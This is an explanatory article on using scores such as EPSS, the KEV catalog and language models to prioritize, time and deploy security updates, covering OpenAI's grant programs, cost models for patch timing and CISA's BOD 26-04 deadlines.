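# Using AI to prioritize, schedule and deploy security updates

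## What patch management is and why OpenAI asked for AI to improve it

Patch management is the work of keeping an organization's computers supplied with security updates. A security update, or patch, is a change that a software maker issues to remove one or more vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. The people who manage updates find out which ones apply to their machines, rank, test, schedule and install them, and then check that the installation worked. They usually have more updates waiting than they can install at once. Each installation also carries a risk, because a machine may have to restart at a bad moment or the update may break something.

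Several public lists and scores guide this work. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list of known vulnerabilities. Each entry, also called a CVE, has its own identifier. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, but it does not measure how likely an attack is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have exploited, meaning used in an attack. EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.

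### From release to verified installation

A flaw in Microsoft's email program Outlook, CVE-2026-124194, illustrates the path a single fix takes. According to *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026), the attacker sends a crafted message file and persuades someone to open it. Outlook then connects to a network location the attacker controls, without showing its usual warning, and sends a value derived from the user's password. The attacker can use that value to log in as the user.

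Microsoft released the fix on November 10, 2026, which was Patch Tuesday, the day each month when the company publishes most of its security updates. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers were using it before a fix existed. CISA added it to the KEV catalog shortly after Microsoft's announcement, according to Otto (2026) in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*.

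*Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes what Microsoft does before it releases a Windows security update. Engineers confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix, test whether older functions still work, and try the update in a range of environments. Customers can also try the non-security part of the next monthly update about two weeks early.

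The customer's part begins when Microsoft releases the fix. Staff need an inventory that shows which machines run the affected editions of Office. They decide how urgent the fix is, install it on a few test machines, and check whether everyday applications still run. Then they install it on increasingly large groups, preferably in maintenance windows, agreed periods when a system may go down for changes. If something breaks, they need a rollback, a way to return a machine to its earlier state. For Windows, Microsoft can sometimes reverse only the faulty change and leave the other security fixes in place.

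The last step, verification, is easy to skip. A laptop that was switched off during the rollout, or that still needs a restart, remains open to attack even if the management console lists the update as approved. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) quotes advice about Apple's November updates from Lee Neely, an instructor at the security training organization SANS Institute: "don't assume the fixes went out automatically."

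### Why a count of CVEs is not a count of installations

One update often fixes many CVEs. In November 2026, Adobe fixed 110 CVEs in nine bulletins, by Childs' count, including 13 in Photoshop. An office whose only Adobe product was Photoshop had one update to install. The month before, 11 Adobe bulletins covered 174 CVEs, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026).

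Windows fixes come bundled too, in a cumulative monthly update. A hypothetical company with 2,000 laptops, all running Windows and Photoshop, would have two packages to test and 4,000 installations to complete in an ordinary month, whether the packages fix 20 CVEs or 800. For Windows, then, effort is mostly better spent deciding which machines to update first than picking among the individual fixes in a cumulative update. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026), a guide for system administrators, recommends starting with devices that face the internet, handle logins or hold valuable data.

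The number of CVEs still matters because someone has to work out whether any of them are urgent. Reading every entry is unrealistic at more than a thousand a month. In October, Microsoft began sorting its CVEs into "risk cohorts", groups meant to help customers with their own analysis. Microsoft calls the cohorts exploratory, and they do not replace the assessment of individual CVEs.

### OpenAI's 2023 list and what followed

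In June 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program. One of the 16 project ideas it offered was "Optimize patch management processes to improve prioritization, scheduling, and deployment of security updates." The idea listed just above it was "Automatically patch vulnerabilities."

OpenAI had good reason to list patch management separately from automatically patching vulnerabilities. Automatically patching a vulnerability means changing the code to remove the flaw, which is a job for the software's maker or someone else with access to the code. Patch management starts once an update is finished, and every organization that runs the software has to do it. A hospital, for example, cannot rewrite Outlook, but it can decide when and how to install Microsoft's updates.

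OpenAI offered support in increments of $10,000, as model credits, direct funding or an equivalent, so the fund could cover at most 100 grants of the smallest size. It excluded offensive-security projects, strongly preferred practical tools and methods, and wanted grantees to share their work for the greatest public benefit. It gave no separate reason for each idea on the list. In its general argument, it cited the old security saying that a defender must be right every time and an attacker only once, and answered that defenders can coordinate where attackers cannot. Patch management fits the saying rather well, because one forgotten machine can be enough to let an attacker in even when a fix already exists.

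There is little later information about this idea. In *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024), OpenAI reported more than 600 applications and described eight projects as "a few" of those it had supported. They ranged from protecting language models against malicious instructions hidden in their input to training investigators of atrocities. A company called Coguard was using AI to find badly configured software, a related problem, and a Boston University group was working on models that detect and fix flaws in code. None of the eight was mainly about managing updates. By March 2025, the program had funded 28 projects from over a thousand applications, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI has described only some of the recipients, so one of the others may well have received a grant for patch management.

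The same March 2025 announcement made "software patching" a priority for new grants, but OpenAI explained the phrase as "Leveraging AI to detect and patch vulnerabilities," which is the other entry on the 2023 list. OpenAI's later support had the same focus: in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in model credits and looked for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the first recipients as Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and the vulnerability researchers Calif and Trail of Bits.

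In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Daybreak* (2026) that finding vulnerabilities had been the hard part, but "the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities." Daybreak is OpenAI's cyber-defense program, which combines models, tools and partnerships. Its Codex Security tool looks for flaws in a customer's code and proposes fixes. Between March and June, the tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. The program also includes Patch the Planet, which pays security researchers to work with the maintainers of open-source projects such as cURL and Python. OpenAI named "helping teams deploy the fix" among the steps that give a vulnerability report its value, but its published figures count flaws fixed in code and don't show how many machines received an update.

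Later additions come somewhat closer to the 2023 idea. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that utilities with few resources will be able to use the program to prioritize their most serious risks and to develop and test patches.

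As maintainers get better at fixing flaws in their software, the people who run it have more updates to install. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (October 2026) describes two months of work on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Calif had found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, the security company Wiz had found both independently, and PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes. Everyone who ran an affected site then had an urgent update to install.

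### The load in late 2026

Security Garden's *Microsoft November 2025 security updates* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed 63 CVEs in its own products that month. In October 2026 it fixed 1,413, a record. For November 2026, Otto gives 1,094, the number in Microsoft's formal list, including 726 in Windows and 174 in Office. Krebs gives 1,093, and Childs gives about 1,090 but remarks that the exact number may no longer matter. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) has a higher figure, possibly because it includes flaws the others leave out. Security Garden's own total for November 2025 rises to 68 if it includes five flaws in Chromium, the open-source code beneath Microsoft's browser. On any of these counts for November 2026, Microsoft fixed at least 17 times as many flaws as the 63 it fixed in its own products a year earlier.

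Few of these flaws lead to known attacks. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told CyberScoop that AI is "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles." Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, told Krebs that there had been some 95,000 new CVEs across all vendors in 2026, while CISA had added 217 vulnerabilities to the KEV catalog, or about one for every 440 new CVEs. The catalog does not contain every exploited flaw. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure, and found 21 marked as exploited, compared with 23 the year before.

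AI finds more flaws, which means more updates to install, and it shortens the time between an update and an attack. Microsoft runs several AI models over Windows code and checks each suspected flaw automatically before an engineer sees it, and outside researchers use similar methods. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), published in May, Microsoft told customers to expect larger releases for some time. Once an update is released, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was, and an attacker can work backward from there to an attack that works on every machine still without the fix. This comparison used to take skill and patience. Childs thinks AI is better at it than at finding and exploiting unknown bugs in software whose source code is secret, and he interprets the small number of zero-days in November that way. If he is right, flat counts of flaws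 known to be exploited at release are less reassuring than they look, because they leave out the attacks that come afterward.

Organizations were falling behind on patching even before this surge. Verizon, the US telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of security breaches, the Data Breach Investigations Report, whose 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 these organizations fully fixed 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities in their systems, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. They partly fixed 58% and left 16% unfixed, according to the news site Blizine (2026). Tenable, which sells software that scans for vulnerabilities, writes in *Vulnerability Watch* that it supplied data on fixes for the study. The sample therefore probably leans toward organizations that already scan their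 systems, and others may well be doing worse.

The drop from 38% to 26% came as the queue grew, so it doesn't necessarily show growing negligence. The median organization had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to fix, up from 11, according to CISO Platform, a site for security executives. Thirty-eight percent of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four. Multiplying a median by an overall share is crude, but it suggests that the typical organization completed about as many fixes as before while more vulnerabilities arrived. The data also predate the boom in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so AI cannot explain the decline, though it has since made the queue longer.

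### Which, when and how

An organization in this position has to decide which updates to install first, and severity alone is a poor guide. The Outlook flaw scored only 6.5 on CVSS, but attackers were already using it. Adobe's update for its conferencing product Connect fixed flaws that scored 10.0, but none were known to be under attack. Childs put the Outlook fix at the top of his list.

An organization also has to decide when to install each update. Delay leaves machines open to attack, but rushing can cause an outage during working hours or mean installing an untested update. US federal civilian agencies have less freedom over timing because a CISA directive of June 2026, BOD 26-04, sets deadlines for them.

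Staff also have to choose whether to update every machine at once or start with a small group and watch it before continuing. They need to decide what to check between groups, what would make them stop, how to undo a bad update, and how much of this they will let an AI agent do.

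## Choosing which updates to install first

To prioritize updates, an organization needs some idea of which flaws attackers will use next. Unlike CVSS, EPSS was designed to provide this. It gives every published CVE a new score each day, and anyone can download the scores for free.

### How EPSS arrives at a score

The first version of EPSS was a formula with 16 variables, simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It became a machine-learning model in 2022. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which used 1,477 variables. They include whether attack code is public, how often people mention the flaw on Twitter, which company makes the product, how old the CVE is, and the individual ratings behind its CVSS score. Public attack code was the most influential group of variables, and the most influential single variable was the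 number of references in the CVE entry.

Four organizations that run networks of attack sensors, including Fortinet and the Shadowserver Foundation, supplied the attack records used to train EPSS. Their sensors log any attempt that matches a known pattern, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they recorded attempts against 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published. EPSS therefore counts a CVE as exploited if a sensor recorded an attempt against it, which is a looser standard than a successful break-in.

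The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts CVEs into groups through a series of questions, such as whether attack code is public, and gives an estimate for each group. Training starts with one tree and adds more in turn, each fitted to the errors that remain. Version 3 went through 65 rounds of this, and the trees' combined output became the probability. Jacobs and colleagues also trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on the same data, but it ranked CVEs slightly less well.

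The scores also need to be calibrated. If EPSS gives a hundred CVEs a score of 2%, attackers should exploit about two of them. To check this, Jacobs and colleagues scored every CVE as of December 1, 2022, and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days. Predicted and observed rates matched closely. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where zero is perfect. It was low partly because exploitation is rare. Attackers exploited only about 4% of CVEs that month, so forecasting 4% for every CVE would have scored about 0.04.

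### How much work a better ranking saves

Effort is the share of all CVEs that a rule selects for fixing. Efficiency is the share of the selected CVEs that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited CVEs that the rule selects. The figures below are from the December 2022 test by Jacobs and colleagues, except the efficiency at 0.088, which follows from their other numbers.

| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
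|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | about 46% | 82% |
| Top 15% by EPSS | 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |

A lower threshold catches more of the exploited flaws, but each extra fix is less likely to matter. A small team might reasonably set the threshold at 0.36.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the model's fourth version with the common rule of fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells related services. The rule selected 50.7% of about 239,000 CVEs with a CVSS score, or roughly 121,000. Attackers exploited about 6% of those in the following 30 days, so around 114,000 of the fixes would have addressed flaws with no recorded attack in that period. The rule's selection included 74.6% of all the exploited CVEs. To include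 a similar share, EPSS had to select only 6% of the CVEs, or about 14,300. Attackers exploited 47% of these, which leaves about 7,600 fixes for flaws with no recorded attack. No organization runs all the software on the CVE list, but a hypothetical company with 3,000 open CVEs in the same proportions would have about 180 to fix using EPSS, compared with 1,520 under the CVSS rule.

Version 5 replaced version 4 on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 4, a 23% improvement. The announcement doesn't name the metric, but says that a perfect model would score 1 and a random guess about 0.025. That is consistent with the area under the precision-recall curve, the metric used in the version 3 paper, which is roughly the average efficiency across all levels of coverage. On that metric,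 a random ranking's score equals the share of CVEs that attackers exploit, here about one in 40. The 0.633 does not mean that version 5 is right 63% of the time. Version 3 scored 0.78 in 2022, but on different attack data, so comparing the two scores is not very informative. Empirical Security tested its own model and reported the result for a single day.

EPSS version 4 did less well in an independent test. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that CVEs had 30 days after publication, took the top 5% by EPSS and by CVSS, and checked which ones CISA added to the KEV catalog in the next 180 days. For CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025, the EPSS list included 16 of the 40 that were later added, and the CVSS list included 5. For CVEs published in the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS list included 3 of 11 and the CVSS list included 4.

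CVSS also produced too many tied scores to determine the whole list. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of its 1,919 places went to flaws scored 9.8. Many more flaws had that score, and Martinuz and Ceravolo chose among them by publication date. Even the best possible choice would have caught only 9 of the 40. In the 2026 group, a different choice could have put CVSS behind EPSS or further ahead, so that result is weak evidence that CVSS is better.

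EPSS's coverage was 40% in the 2025 group, far below the roughly 75% in the developer's comparison, probably because the task was harder. Empirical Security counted every CVE with attack activity, including old flaws that attackers have used for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only recent CVEs that CISA had not yet listed, which is closer to the problem of prioritizing a new batch of updates.

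### Resetting the threshold when the model changes

A threshold that suits one version of EPSS may not suit the next. The scores are probabilities of recorded attacks, so they shift when the developers change which attacks are recorded. Version 4 added malware activity and detections on individual computers. Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* shows that the same threshold selected a different number of CVEs under version 4 than under version 3.

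Version 5 changed scores again. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a page that tracks one flaw, shows that flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on June 15, the day version 5 came out. The new model is the most likely reason. A team with a 0.5% threshold would have found this flaw in its queue overnight, possibly with many others.

Old thresholds are still in use. A 2026 patching guide in VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* uses 0.088, the 2023 paper's figure for version 3. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, offers a script that labels scores from 0.10 as medium, from 0.50 as high and from 0.90 as critical. Teams should check how many of their own CVEs a threshold selects before they adopt it. Setting the threshold by capacity is safer. A team that can handle 200 CVEs a month can sort its open CVEs by EPSS score from highest to lowest, use the 200th score as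 its threshold, and repeat this for each new version.

### From flaws to updates

To rank updates, an organization must combine the scores of all the flaws that each one fixes. Risk Based Prioritization's *Grouped EPSS* does this by calculating the chance that attackers exploit none of the flaws and subtracting it from 1. Suppose an update fixes 50 flaws, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. Each has a 98% chance of going unexploited, so the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. By this measure, the update should come before one that fixes a single flaw with a 30% chance of exploitation, even though none of the 50 flaws would attract attention alone.

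This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, but flaws in the same product often aren't. One researcher may publish attack code for several at once, or a criminal group may take an interest in the product and try them all. If attackers exploited either all 50 flaws or none, the chance of at least one being exploited would be 2%. If the flaws came in ten independent groups of five, and attackers exploited all or none of each group, the chance would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. In both cases, the single flaw at 30% should be fixed first. The large update should go first only if its 50 flaws are equivalent to at least 18 independent ones. Dependence can also raise the chance, because attackers who need only one way in may pick one flaw and ignore the rest. If they always used exactly one of the 50, the chance would be 100%.

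Small errors in the scores add up too. If the true chance for each flaw is 1% rather than 2%, the 64% falls to about 39%. The formula is also little help for a very large update. With the 726 Windows flaws of November 2026, a chance of only 0.5% each would give 97%, and most months would look equally urgent. The formula is more useful for comparing smaller updates or finding machines with many neglected updates.

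Even if the 64% is correct, it is the chance of an attack somewhere on the internet, not at a particular company. EPSS has no data on whether an attacker can reach a given machine, how much the organization depends on it, or what other defenses protect it. An update scored at 30% for the gateway that staff use to log in from home should usually come before one scored at 64% for an isolated test machine. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* acknowledges that most security teams get stuck on assessing these local factors. The gap is real, though the company has a reason to stress it because it sells models that it trains on a customer's own systems.

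If an organization multiplied the EPSS score by numbers for exposure and importance, those numbers would mostly be guesses. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method from CISA and Carnegie Mellon University, uses analysts' judgments instead. Analysts judge whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much it could harm the organization's mission or people. A decision tree turns the answers into one of four outcomes, ranging from "Track" (wait) to "Act" (fix the flaw at once).

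### Anthropic's rule and the case against it

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a simpler rule. Its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* tells organizations to patch everything in the KEV catalog immediately and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. It doesn't suggest a threshold. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate*, which defends the rule, would base the threshold on the team's capacity or risk tolerance.

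The KEV catalog is a good place to start because it is a short list backed by strong evidence, but it shouldn't be treated as complete. It covered 5.9% of the CVEs that EPSS's sensors detected under attack in December 2022, and Empirical Security later put the number under attack at about 12,000 a month. VulnCheck, a private company, keeps a wider list of exploited flaws, which had only 4,599 CVEs according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). Some of the difference comes from definitions. The sensors count failed attempts and can't distinguish criminals' probes from researchers'. CISA adds a flaw to KEV only if there is credible evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy.

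CISA can also be late to add flaws to its catalog. *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) describes a flaw in the software platform GitLab that had public attack code in January 2024, but CISA did not add it until May. The same month, CISA added a flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing system, more than three years after researchers had reported widespread attacks. EPSS had scored the Flink flaw at 90% since March 2023, so anyone following the second half of Anthropic's rule would have fixed it a year before CISA listed it.

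The KEV catalog doesn't rank its entries, and attackers may no longer be exploiting some of the flaws it lists. Sensors detected attacks on only about half of them in December 2022. An organization with more KEV flaws than it can fix this week still has to choose which to fix first, and exposure and EPSS scores are both reasonable ways to do that.

EPSS also has a timing problem, because its scores are often still low when CISA adds a vulnerability to KEV. Parla looked at KEV entries from March 2023 to July 2024 with CVSS scores of 9 or more. Of the 57 with CVE numbers from 2023 or later, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores before CISA listed them. Among all 250 entries from the period, more than two thirds scored below 0.36 just before listing. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) found a similar pattern in 22 later entries, where every score jumped two days after the listing.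 Netzer works for Nucleus, which sells a rival way to rank vulnerabilities. KEV membership was also an input to EPSS version 3, so if version 4 kept it, the listing itself caused some of that jump.

A study that looks only at exploited flaws will make even an accurate forecast look bad. Suppose a forecast correctly gives each of 1,000 flaws a 3% chance of exploitation. Attackers will exploit about 30 of them, and a study of only those 30 will find that every one had a low score. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided this problem by ranking all the eligible CVEs, and EPSS did much better than CVSS in that larger group.

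That shows EPSS isn't useless, but it doesn't help the organizations hit by those 30 attacks. When an attack follows an update within hours, a daily score that depends partly on attack code and public discussion will often arrive too late. A low score is therefore a poor reason to postpone an update for a system that faces the internet, though it is a much better reason when attackers can't easily reach the machine.

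Outsiders also cannot verify much of how EPSS works. In a critique of version 2, CERT/CC (2022), a vulnerability research center at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that only a handful of people could see the code and data. Even the critique's author, who belonged to the EPSS group at FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes the scores, could not see them. Only about 10% of CVEs had a detection signature, so the sensors could not record attacks on the other 90%. CERT/CC guessed that the sensors were mostly in ordinary office networks in North America, and advised against using EPSS to protect industrial equipment in factories, hospitals or infrastructure.

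Later versions of EPSS address some of these problems. Version 3 came with a detailed paper and used more sources of attack data, and version 4 added further sources. The daily scores are public, so Martinuz and Ceravolo could test them without access to the model. CERT/CC itself now has a guide to using the scores, *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points*. But the data, model and code remain closed, as Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) note in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. Version 3 still relied mainly on sensors at the edge of networks, and Jacobs and colleagues warned that these are poor at detecting attacks on medical and industrial devices. A hospital can therefore follow Anthropic's rule for its office computers but needs other evidence to prioritize updates for its infusion pumps.

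### What language models can add

Language models could do some of the reading that all these methods require. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT, Llama, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini models to assign CVSS ratings to more than 31,000 recent CVEs from their descriptions. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of about 79% on each component of the score, according to *Narratives Mislead* (2026). A CVSS base score has eight components, so if the errors were independent and equally common across components, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of CVEs. Many mistakes came from descriptions that were ambiguous or left out necessary details. Newer models may well interpret descriptions better, but they can't recover details missing from them.

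Assigning triage categories proved harder. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) gave four models 384 CVEs and asked them to make the four SSVC judgments, wording the request in twelve ways. Gemini did best on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, with an F1 score of 0.79 out of 1. F1 combines efficiency and coverage. Gemini's best F1 score on harm to the mission or to people was 0.43.

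The researchers then ran the answers through the SSVC decision tree for an imagined organization where an attack could endanger lives, and compared the outcomes with those from CISA's own annotations. Agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four models tended to exaggerate the urgency, which is a problem in a tool meant to shorten the list of urgent updates. They were cheap models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the exact figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

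Both studies mix two kinds of work. One is reading to find out which versions an advisory covers, whether the attack needs a password, and whether the flaw matters only if a certain feature is on. The answers already exist, and a person can check them. Anthropic recommends using a model for this kind of work, including removing duplicate findings, estimating exposure from the information it has about the organization's systems, and drafting the work orders.

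Suppose an advisory applies to versions 4.0 to 4.6 of a program, but only when remote login is on. A model with access to the inventory might find 300 copies of the program, 120 of them in that range, and 9 of those with remote login on. Those 9 should be updated first. The serious mistake is wrongly ruling out a machine, because nobody will look at it again, so staff should spend most of their checking time on the machines the model ruled out.

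Forecasting attacks is different because it depends on what attackers do next, and a language model has no network of sensors. A model can look up whether someone has already reported an attack, but it shouldn't guess. There is little evidence that language models forecast better than EPSS. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies, calls EPSS a strong baseline for this task and notes that few of the studies report calibration. Without calibration, a model's "2%" can't be used in the calculation for an update with 50 flaws. For now, it makes more sense to use a language model to read the advisories and check the inventory, and to take the probability from EPSS.

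## Deciding how soon to install, given the cost of downtime

After ranking its updates, a team still has to choose when to install each one. Waiting gives other users time to find faults in the update, but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw it fixes. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) expressed this choice as a formula in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*.

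### Weighing a bad update against a break-in

In the formula, installing an update *t* days after its release costs the labor of installing it, plus the probability that it fails times the cost of recovering from the failure. Not installing it costs the probability of a break-in times the cost of recovering from that. The probability of failure, p_fail(t), falls as other users try the update and report problems. The probability of a break-in, p_breach(t), rises as attack tools spread. If the labor costs next to nothing, and a break-in costs C times as much to recover from as a failed update, the team should install on the first day when

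p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

With C at 10, for example, that day comes when the probability of a break-in reaches a tenth of the probability of failure.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues looked up 136 CVEs from 1999 to 2001. Twenty-four had no patch. Of the 112 patches for the rest, the makers later revised or withdrew 20 (18%), and three of the replacements were faulty too. The median time before news of a problem came out was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. A plot of how long it took to resolve the problems bent at about 10 and 30 days, so the researchers suggested installing updates at one of those points.

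The 10-day figure is less reliable than it seems. The median time for a problem to come to light was 17.5 days, so at least half of the 20 bad patches still looked fine on day 10. The sample is small, and Beattie and colleagues warned that the bends might be accidental. One patch they counted as bad, from Microsoft, did no harm for four months, until it conflicted with a later service pack. Waiting also depends on others installing the patch first, so the advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

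They had no usable curve for p_breach because the incident data came from voluntary reports and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable. Earlier research had found that attacks peaked long after an update came out, but that is a poor guide now that attackers can use AI to work backward from an update to the flaw. The 10- and 30-day figures are based only on patch quality, so they are not a safe default for a system that faces the internet. EPSS can supply part of the missing estimate of p_breach.

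### Where the total cost is lowest

Suppose an update has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 outage if a company installs it on the day of release. The expected cost of an outage is then $10,000, and suppose it falls to 10,000e^(−t/10) if the company waits *t* days. Each day of delay also carries a 0.1% chance of a $400,000 break-in, which adds an expected $400. The total expected cost is 10,000e^(−t/10) + 400t. The last column of the table gives the total for a more exposed system, where each day of delay adds $1,200.

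| Days waited | Expected failure cost | Expected attack cost at $400 a day | Total | Total at $1,200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $6,065 | $2,000 | $8,065 | $12,065 |
| 9 | $4,066 | $3,600 | $7,666 | $14,866 |
| 14 | $2,466 | $5,600 | $8,066 | $19,266 |
| 30 | $498 | $12,000 | $12,498 | $36,498 |

Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it lowers the failure cost by more than it raises the attack cost. After t days, the failure cost is falling at a rate of 1,000e^(−t/10) dollars a day. If the attack cost rises by $400 a day, the best time to install is after about 9.2 days, when the two rates are equal. If it rises by $1,200 a day, the company should install at once, because the failure cost never falls faster than $1,000 a day.

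Beattie and colleagues use a different rule, which is to install when the expected failure cost has fallen to the level of the expected attack cost, where the two curves cross. At $400 a day the curves cross at about 9.6 days, which happens to be close to the best time to install. At $1,200 they cross at about 5 days, where the total cost is about $12,000, or $2,000 more than installing at once. In general the crossing point minimizes only the larger of the two costs, although the paper describes it as minimizing the total risk. The rule mistakenly compares installing today with not installing. The alternative to installing today is usually installing tomorrow, so the decision should depend on how much each cost changes overnight.

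The estimates don't have to be very precise. If the daily attack cost is $400, installing on any date between day 5 and day 14 costs at most about $400 more than installing on the best date. It matters more whether the daily attack cost is above or below $1,000, because waiting saves money only below that point. A company can lower that threshold with a staged rollout. If the rollout cut the initial failure cost from $10,000 to $4,000, installing at once would be cheapest even at a daily attack cost of $400.

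### The federal deadlines

CISA sets update deadlines for US federal civilian agencies, so they don't make this calculation for each update. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency answers four questions about each flaw on each machine. Can outsiders reach the machine through a public network? Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would the attack give total or only partial control of the machine?

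The answers combine in 16 ways. The deadlines below are from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people who build the directive into their tools.

| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
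| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. The forensic check is included because an update fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already exploited it. CISA's guidance, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, recommends saving memory and other short-lived evidence before applying the patch, with both steps done within 24 hours of the KEV listing. Analysts then look for signs of unauthorized access and write a report within 72 hours.

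Under BOD 26-04, an agency has three days to fix a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on a public web server without logging in, because an attacker can automate the whole attack and gain total control. A flaw in a drawing program on an engineer's workstation that outsiders cannot reach also gives an attacker total control, but only if the engineer opens a malicious file. Such a flaw typically scores 7.8 on CVSS, so the common rule of fixing everything scored 7 or higher would cover it. Under the directive, it can wait for the next upgrade, which may be years away, unless CISA adds it to the KEV catalog, in which case the agency has 14 days.

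The directive combines and replaces two older ones, according to CISA (2026). BOD 19-02 covered internet-facing systems and gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. BOD 22-01 created the KEV catalog in 2021 and usually gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, whatever machine it was on. Under the new table, the three-day deadline for the worst flaws on exposed machines applies even if CISA has not yet listed them, so late listings do less harm. But none of the four questions concerns the cost of downtime or the chance of a bad update, so an agency gets the same three days for a brochure website as for a system that pays benefits.

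CISA applied the table to the vulnerabilities at one large agency. About 1% were due within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. For an agency with 100,000 open vulnerabilities, counting a vulnerability once for each machine it affects, that would be 1,000 urgent fixes and 60,000 deferrals. The analysis suggests that the deferrals can free up a lot of staff time, but it doesn't show that staff can finish the urgent fixes within three days.

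Agencies have 180 days from June 10, 2026, until December 7, to comply fully with the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, chose the same date for its matching rules. Tod Beardsley, who formerly ran the KEV section at CISA and now works at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. His doubt seems reasonable, since the median time to fully fix a KEV vulnerability in Verizon's 2025 data was 43 days.

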